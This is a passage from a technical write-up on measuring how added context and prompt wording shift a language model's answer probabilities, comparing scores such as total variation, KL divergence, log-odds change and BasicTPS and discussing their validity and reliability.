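The evidence for a Clinton effect is only suggestive. The Clinton paragraph scored lower than all six object paragraphs, but any irrelevant paragraph would have a one-in-seven chance of doing so. With 19 control paragraphs instead of six, that chance would fall to one in 20. The opening paragraphs also vary in length. The object paragraphs had little effect on the Mistral models, so the one-point shift does not occur in all language models.

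### Removing one claim at a time

A control context measures the effect of a whole text. To find out which part of it matters, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *SCORE*, remove one claim at a time. They studied answers to questions about natural hazards, each based on five research abstracts. GPT-4o first extracted the separate claims from the abstracts. An open model then calculated how probable the existing answer was with all the claims, and again with one missing:

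contribution of a claim = confidence with all claims − confidence without that claim

Confidence here is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Removing a claim reduced it by 1.3–1.7% on average, and by 6–10% at most. These drops compound across tokens, so if confidence in a 200-token answer falls by 1.6%, the probability of the whole answer falls to about 4% of what it was.

Removing claims one at a time can miss influential claims when several support the same answer. Shomee and colleagues ask for unique, non-redundant claims, which removes duplicates, but different claims can still support the same answer. For example, one sentence might say that Austria's constitution names German, and another that its parliament publishes laws in German. The probability of the answer "German" might be 0.90 with neither sentence, 0.98 with either one alone, and 0.99 with both. Removing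 one of the two sentences then lowers the probability by only 0.01, while removing both lowers it by 0.09.

The opposite error occurs when claims affect the answer only in combination. "Austria has the same official language as Liechtenstein" may have no effect until another sentence states that Liechtenstein's is German. If the two together raise the probability of "German" from 0.90 to 0.99, removing either one lowers it by 0.09, so their separate contributions add up to 0.18, twice the actual increase.

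Averaging a claim's effect over every order in which the claims could be added solves both problems. In each example, the two sentences would then get 0.045 each, for a total of 0.09. But this requires measuring the model's confidence for every combination of claims, and ten claims have 1,024. Removing a claim also shortens the context, so researchers should compare the effect with that of removing an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

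### How much difference wording makes

The size of the noise floor partly depends on how sensitive a model is to wording. An early attempt to measure this from probabilities was the index of Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*. They wrote many versions of a prompt with the same intent and collected a response to each. For every pair of versions, they compared how likely the model was to give one version's response under the other version:

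index = average of | ln *p*(response, other version) − ln *p*(response, own version) | / tokens in the response

If two phrasings of the Austrian question both produce "German", with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60, the index is 0.41 even though the answer is the same. The index uses absolute values, so rises and falls can't cancel.

They tested eight models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 20 versions of each type for every prompt. These are the results for three of them, on exam questions from MMLU and open-ended requests from a dataset called Alpaca:

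| Model | MMLU: spelling errors | MMLU: new template | MMLU: paraphrase | Alpaca: spelling errors | Alpaca: new template | Alpaca: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.083 | 1.120 | 0.160 | 0.146 | 0.202 | 0.252 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.086 | 1.106 | 0.110 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.065 | 1.222 | 0.108 | 0.180 | 0.217 | 0.242 |

A template is the fixed layout around the question. On the five-token MMLU responses, Llama 2's average of 0.160 for paraphrases means that the probability of the whole response changes by a factor of about 2.2. For templates, the factor is about 270, so contexts and controls need identical templates.

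Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a mathematical reason. They treat a token's log-probability as a function of the model's internal state, a long list of numbers. For a small change in that state,

change in log-probability ≤ steepness of the function × distance between the two states

The function's steepness is the length of its gradient. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the later layers. The researchers argue that this makes it hard to keep the log-probabilities equal.

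However, a high upper limit allows a large change without showing that one occurs. The formula is also an approximation that works only for small distances, so it guarantees little at a distance of 70. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which sensitivity consistently fell when the internal states were forced to match at one layer. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

They also report that in most of these models, the template explains more of the variation in logits than the question does. This result may exaggerate the template's effect on answers, since logits can change while the probabilities stay the same.

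Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measure changes in how a model combines words. They hide different words in a question and record the log-odds of the correct answer each time. For two words, the interaction is

log-odds with both − log-odds with only the first − log-odds with only the second + log-odds with neither

For example, "green" and "hand" together can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. If the four log-odds are 1.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the interaction is 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.2. The researchers calculate each interaction under two templates and divide the difference between the two values by their average size. They then average the results over the larger interactions to get a score from 0 to 2.

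Across 50 open models, the scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest score is high, since for a single interaction that keeps its sign, it would mean a change in size by a factor of about 4.5. In the case studies, 60–80% of the larger interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

The answer distribution may have been more stable than the interactions, because the interactions add up to the log-odds and large changes in opposite directions can cancel. Any interaction that changes sign also scores the maximum of 2, whether it goes from 0.50 to −0.50 or from 0.50 to −0.01. The score is useful for studying how a model reaches an answer, but it can't serve as the noise floor for a persuasion score.

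Adding a worked example to the prompt usually reduces sensitivity on both indices, but the results for instruction tuning differ. Qin and colleagues found that it made models less sensitive, including on open-ended tasks, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues found that it often made them more sensitive, especially on those tasks.

### Does the scoring method create the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they first scored the open models by comparing the log-likelihoods of the answer options. Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another model instead judged whether the written answers were correct,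 the standard deviation fell to 0.005, and the rank correlation between the four open models' results under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

(Hua and colleagues also report that the judged accuracies span a range of 0.17. With 12 templates, that would require a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

This explanation fits some of the results above. The POSIX index uses the probability of an exact string, so it rises if one template leads a model to write "B" and another "(b)". That may be why templates had such a large effect on multiple-choice questions. A worked example shows the model which format to use, and adding one reduced Mistral 7B's template score from 1.222 to 0.200. But the instruction-tuned version's score fell only from 1.464 to 1.387, so format may not be the whole explanation.

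The argument does not explain the political shifts. D'Avenia and Basile also had a model label free-text answers, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 91% of 200 responses. Random labelling errors would not move the scores consistently to the right. The comparison is imperfect because D'Avenia and Basile added paragraphs, while Hua and colleagues changed only the template.

A model's accuracy can also stay steady across templates while its answers to individual questions change. When human annotators checked a sample of Hua and colleagues' answers, only 73% of the questions were consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%.

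Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding and measured accuracy, so their results can't rule out shifts in the answer distribution that leave the output answer unchanged. Their criticism still applies to persuasion scores based on exact strings or first tokens. Researchers can test for this problem by calculating the excess over the control twice, once from those strings or tokens and once from sampled replies grouped by meaning. If the excess appears only in the first calculation, the context has probably changed the form of the answer rather than its content.

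## What must a good measure satisfy?

A score for a context's influence can go wrong in two ways. Its formula may have a flaw, such as ignoring every shift that leaves the top answer unchanged, which simple arithmetic on invented distributions will reveal. Even if the formula is sound, the scores may reflect something other than influence, such as the phrasing of the question, and only experiments can detect this.

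### Eight requirements

Most of the requirements come from papers that proposed a score. Nguyen and colleagues ask for a measure that picks up small shifts even when the greedy answer stays the same. They also want it to reflect how much probability moved, which answers received it, and how similar those are to the original ones. Du and colleagues supply the zero point and the demand for stability under rephrasing, and Hagström and colleagues the demand for comparability. The last requirement, feasible estimation, follows from the limits of sampling and of commercial interfaces. These papers do not phrase their requirements as tests, but each one can become a condition that a researcher can check:

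1. If the context changes no probability, the score is 0.
2. If the context moves probability without changing the top answer, as context A does, the score is not 0.
3. If a context produces only half of a shift, it scores lower than one that produces the whole shift.
4. If a named answer becomes more likely, the score toward it is positive, and if it becomes less likely, the score is negative.
5. If 0.30 of the probability moves from a film rating of 3 to a rating of 9, the score is higher than if it moves from 3 to 4.
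6. Equally influential contexts get equal scores, even if the questions or models have different priors.
7. Rephrasing the context or the question changes the score less than using a clearly stronger or weaker context does.
8. A researcher can estimate the score from the output of a real model at a reasonable cost.

The coherent persuasion score fails the zero condition, and so does the persuasion score when its reference is an average over contexts. Suppose the set of contexts contains only context A and an irrelevant sentence that leaves the Austrian prior unchanged. Measured against their average, the irrelevant sentence scores 0.164 nats, higher than context A's 0.093.

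A stricter condition is that the score is 0 *only* if the answer distribution doesn't change. Total variation distance, KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence all meet this condition. Scores that measure the shift toward a target don't, by design. For example, BasicTPS toward Tagalog is 0 for context B even though the distribution changes.

Most measures pass the halfway test, but they give different relative scores to half a shift. Halfway between the prior and context A's distribution, the probabilities are (0.725, 0.065, 0.21). At this point, total variation distance is 50% of its value for context A, Jensen–Shannon divergence is 40%, KL divergence is 36% and the change in log-odds for Tagalog is 74%. A context with twice the score of another has therefore not necessarily moved the answers twice as far.

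Comparability is the hardest condition to test because it requires a definition of "equally influential". A weaker test is whether the highest possible score depends on the prior. The highest possible persuasion score is ln(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats, with the Austrian prior, but only 1.1 nats if the three languages start out equally likely. With the Austrian prior, BasicTPS can reach 0.98 toward Tagalog but only 0.10 toward German.

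A measure's stability under rephrasing depends on the model and the readout as well as the formula, which can magnify a small difference. Suppose a new phrasing of the Austrian question moves 0.01 of the prior from Tagalog to German, while the distribution with context A stays the same. Context A's persuasion score rises from 0.90 to 1.18, but its total variation distance rises only from 0.38 to 0.39.

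The table compares seven measures. KL is the persuasion score measured against the prior. Measures that need a target use Tagalog. TPS means BasicTPS except in the row on similar answers.

| | Flip rate | Total variation | KL | Jensen–Shannon | Log-odds change | Accumulated context usage | TPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero if nothing changes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
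| Zero only if nothing changes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Registers shifts without a flip | no | yes | yes | yes | if the target's probability changes | yes | if the target's probability changes |
| Half the shift scores lower | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shows direction | only after a flip | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Allows for similar answers | no | no | no | no | no | no | with a suitable cost |
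| Same highest score for any prior | yes | no | no | no | no upper limit | yes | no |
| Context A before and after rephrasing | 0 → 0 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.90 → 1.18 | 0.128 → 0.143 | 3.49 → 4.19 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| Estimate from sampled replies | easy, except near ties | biased upward | can be infinite | biased upward | can be infinite | biased | unbiased |

Accumulated context usage is biased because it scales rises and falls differently. If sampling noise alone moves an answer's estimated probability from 0.02 to 0.03 half the time and to 0.01 the other half, the scaled changes are +0.01 and −0.50, which don't cancel. BasicTPS is the difference between two proportions, so its errors cancel on average.

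### Two conflicts

No measure has a good entry in every row, and part of the reason is that some requirements are incompatible.

A score that ignores which answer is which can't show direction. Total variation distance, KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence all belong to this group, because swapping the names of two answers throughout the calculation leaves the result the same. Consider a prior in which Hungarian and Tagalog are equally likely:

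| | German | Hungarian | Tagalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Context toward Hungarian | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Context toward Tagalog | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Swapping the names "Hungarian" and "Tagalog" leaves the prior unchanged and turns one context's distribution into the other's. Any score of this kind is therefore the same for both contexts, although they shift probability toward different answers. For example, the KL divergence is 0.44 nats for each.

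To show the direction of a shift, a score must be defined relative to a target answer. A sign alone is not enough, since the change in entropy has a sign but is +0.43 nats for both contexts.

The other conflict is between ranking contexts by how many percentage points they move an answer's probability and ranking them by how strong they are as evidence. Suppose one context raises an answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.20, and another raises a different answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.80. The second context ranks higher by points moved, with a gain of 30 points against 18. But the first ranks higher by strength of evidence, because it multiplies the odds by 12.25 and the second multiplies them by only 4. A single score can't agree with both rankings.

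This conflict disappears when the contexts all concern the same question and target. The target then has one starting probability, so the gain in percentage points and the change in log-odds both increase with its final probability. The choice of scale can change the ranking only when the starting probabilities differ, as they do between questions, models and targets.

No experiment can decide which ranking is right, because the rankings rest on different ideas of influence. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) similarly argue that debates which seem to be about fairness formulas are really about what fairness means, and that researchers should say which meaning they are using.

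### Validity and reliability

Jacobs and Wallach borrow their framework from the social sciences, which often study constructs, things that nobody can measure directly. Researchers have to infer socioeconomic status, for example, from income, education and other facts they can observe. A shift in an open model's next-token probabilities is directly observable, but persuasion is a construct, so calling that shift "persuasion" is a further claim that needs evidence.

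A reliable measure gives similar results for similar inputs. Jacobs and Wallach mention a respected New York teacher with over 26 years of experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the score was probably unreliable.

Validity means that a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects, four of which are especially useful for persuasion scores:

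- Convergent validity: the score agrees with other measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity: the score doesn't follow unrelated things, such as how often a model begins its replies with "The".
- Predictive validity: the score predicts related behaviour that was not part of its calculation.
- Hypothesis validity: the score supports well-founded expectations, such as that relevant contexts have more influence than irrelevant ones.

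Researchers increasingly apply these ideas to language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example that results from mathematics benchmarks should agree to some degree if the benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on benchmarks and offers a checklist for improving benchmark validity.

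### How Du and colleagues validated the persuasion score

Du and colleagues used this framework to test their own score. To check convergent validity, they compared persuasion scores with Pythia's generated answers. For 59% of the open questions but only 34% of the yes–no questions, contexts whose answer the model adopted scored significantly higher than contexts that left its answer unchanged.

They tested each topic separately and corrected for the number of tests. For each topic, they shuffled the labels on the answers 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference in scores. A non-significant result doesn't show that the scores were equal, since some topics may have had too few changed answers for a clear result. Still, the evidence is moderate for open questions and weak for yes–no questions.

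Du and colleagues also compared each entity's susceptibility score with its memorization ratio, the share of conflicting contexts that failed to change the model's answer. Susceptibility should fall as this ratio rises. The highest scores did fall, on both open and yes–no questions, and Du and colleagues count this as support. Typical scores also generally fell on open questions, except among entities with the lowest ratios, but they mostly rose on yes–no questions.

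They suggest this is because the original answer to every yes–no question was "Yes". Contexts could have made the model more confident in "Yes", which would raise the susceptibility score without changing the answer. If so, the score correctly measured a change in the distribution, but that change had little to do with how easily the model changes its answer.

Du and colleagues tested reliability by measuring how much the scores varied. The variance was very low across three random samples of contexts and between the two phrasings of each yes–no question. It was higher between the two open phrasings, which they expected because unfinished sentences have more plausible continuations than explicit questions.

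Low variance is incomplete evidence of reliability, because it also depends on how large the scores are. A score that was always 0.03 would have no variance and would be useless. These invented scores for three contexts show the problem:

| | First phrasing | Second phrasing | Average variance between phrasings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes–no question | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.0001 | −0.5 |
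| Open question | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.8, 1.3, 1.8 | 0.045 | 1.0 |

The open question has 450 times the variance of the yes–no question, but its two phrasings rank the contexts identically, while the yes–no phrasings rank them differently. Yes–no questions generally have lower susceptibility scores, which may partly explain their low variance. The correlation between phrasings would be a better test of whether the score reliably ranks contexts.

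### The problem with using flips as a check

Both tests of convergent validity are partly circular, because the model's answers come from the same probabilities as the scores.

Some agreement is even guaranteed. A flip requires a total variation distance of more than half the gap between the two answers. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, this means that every flip of a greedily decoded one-token answer requires

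KL from the prior > ½ × gap²

In the Austrian example, Hungarian's probability starts 0.82 below German's, so no context can make Hungarian the top answer without a KL divergence of at least 0.34 nats. A test showing that answer flips coincide with high scores therefore partly confirms this inequality. The agreement can still be imperfect, because contexts that strengthen the original answer can score highly without a flip, and near ties can flip with tiny scores. Measuring against the average of the contexts would weaken the link further.

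The persuasion score should not agree perfectly with flips either, because it is meant to detect shifts that flips miss. Jacobs and Wallach note that researchers tend to distrust a new measure that differs from an established one, but that a new measure with exactly the same results is probably unnecessary. The differences should be small and well justified.

Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can give "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so it would probably agree with other tools that do the same, even if arrests are a poor guide to crime. Two scores based on the first token, such as a flip count and a persuasion score, could agree for a similar reason, because both will show an effect if a context changes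 only the opening words of the reply. The matching trends in Hagström and colleagues' binary and continuous scores are therefore useful evidence that the scores are consistent, but weaker evidence that either is valid.

### What an independent check would look like

An independent check of a measure needs contexts whose strength is known in advance. In the physics problems of Mishra and colleagues, that strength should be zero, because a perfect solver would give the correct answer the same probability in every version.

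But this establishes how a model *should* respond, and a real model may respond differently. If Qwen's confidence falls when the floor area changes, a positive score correctly measures a real fault in the model, so the problems are better for testing models than for testing measures.

In one type of problem, the versions state the same quantity in different units, such as 200 W, 0.2 kW and 200,000 mW. All five labelled groups of this type counted as sensitive for Qwen. The log-probability of one fixed answer dropped by an average of 9.0 nats, compared with 0.5 nats for problems with an extra irrelevant variable. The larger drop could reflect more uncertainty about the physics or a shift towards answering in another unit, and this measure can't distinguish between the two.

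Nguyen and colleagues came closer to using contexts of graded strength by varying the number of film reviews, but adding more negative reviews hardly changed the score. This could be because one review was enough to shift the model's answers, because the extra reviews repeated the same points, or because the score was insensitive.

A stronger test could use evidence with a known likelihood ratio. Suppose an invented country has one of two official languages, and a witness who names one of them is right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the witness's statement multiplies the odds of that language by 1.5, 3 or 9. The table shows how a program that follows the rule exactly would respond from two starting points:

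| Witness is right | Points gained from 0.50 | Points gained from 0.10 | Change in log-odds from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 75% of the time | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| 90% of the time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.20 |

Researchers could test a measure on this program before using it on a language model. Because they know exactly how the program responds, any error must come from the measure or the sampling. Log-odds and percentage points both rank the three witnesses correctly, but only log-odds give the same evidence the same score from both starting probabilities. A measure of evidence strength should therefore use log-odds, while a measure of how often the printed answer changes should use percentage points.

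They could then give the same statements to a language model and check the scores against its behaviour on another task, such as deciding how many of 100 public leaflets to print in each language. If contexts with higher scores also produced larger changes in the leaflet numbers, this would support the measure's predictive validity. The leaflet numbers come from the same model, but they aren't used to calculate the score.

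### Choosing a measure

Total variation distance is a good default for detecting any influence at all. It is 0 only if nothing changes, is easy to interpret, and stays finite when an answer never appears in one of the samples. Because it is biased upward, researchers should compare it with the distances that control contexts produce. KL divergence from the prior is better if a rare answer would be dangerous and the model's exact probabilities are available.

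BasicTPS is the simplest measure for testing whether context pushes a model toward a named answer, because it is the gain in that answer's probability. Also reporting the total variation distance shows how much probability moved to other answers. If the named answer starts out very unlikely, the change in its log-odds may be more informative, but estimating that change reliably requires token probabilities or many samples.

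For rating scales, distance-based TPS, computed without the refusals, measures movement toward one end of the scale and gives larger moves more weight. The Wasserstein distance between the prior and the context-conditional distribution is better for measuring how much the ratings changed in any direction.

Comparing models is harder because the same question can have very different priors in each. Suppose a context raises the probability of the false answer from 0.02 to 0.20 in one model and from 0.50 to 0.80 in another. The probability rises more in the second model, and BasicTPS is the right measure of how much the context would change what users see. Log-odds, which rise more in the first model, are better for studying how strongly the same claim acts as evidence in each. Comparing only questions on which the target starts at a similar probability in both models largely avoids this conflict.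 For software that acts only on the greedy answer, the flip rate measures what matters to users.
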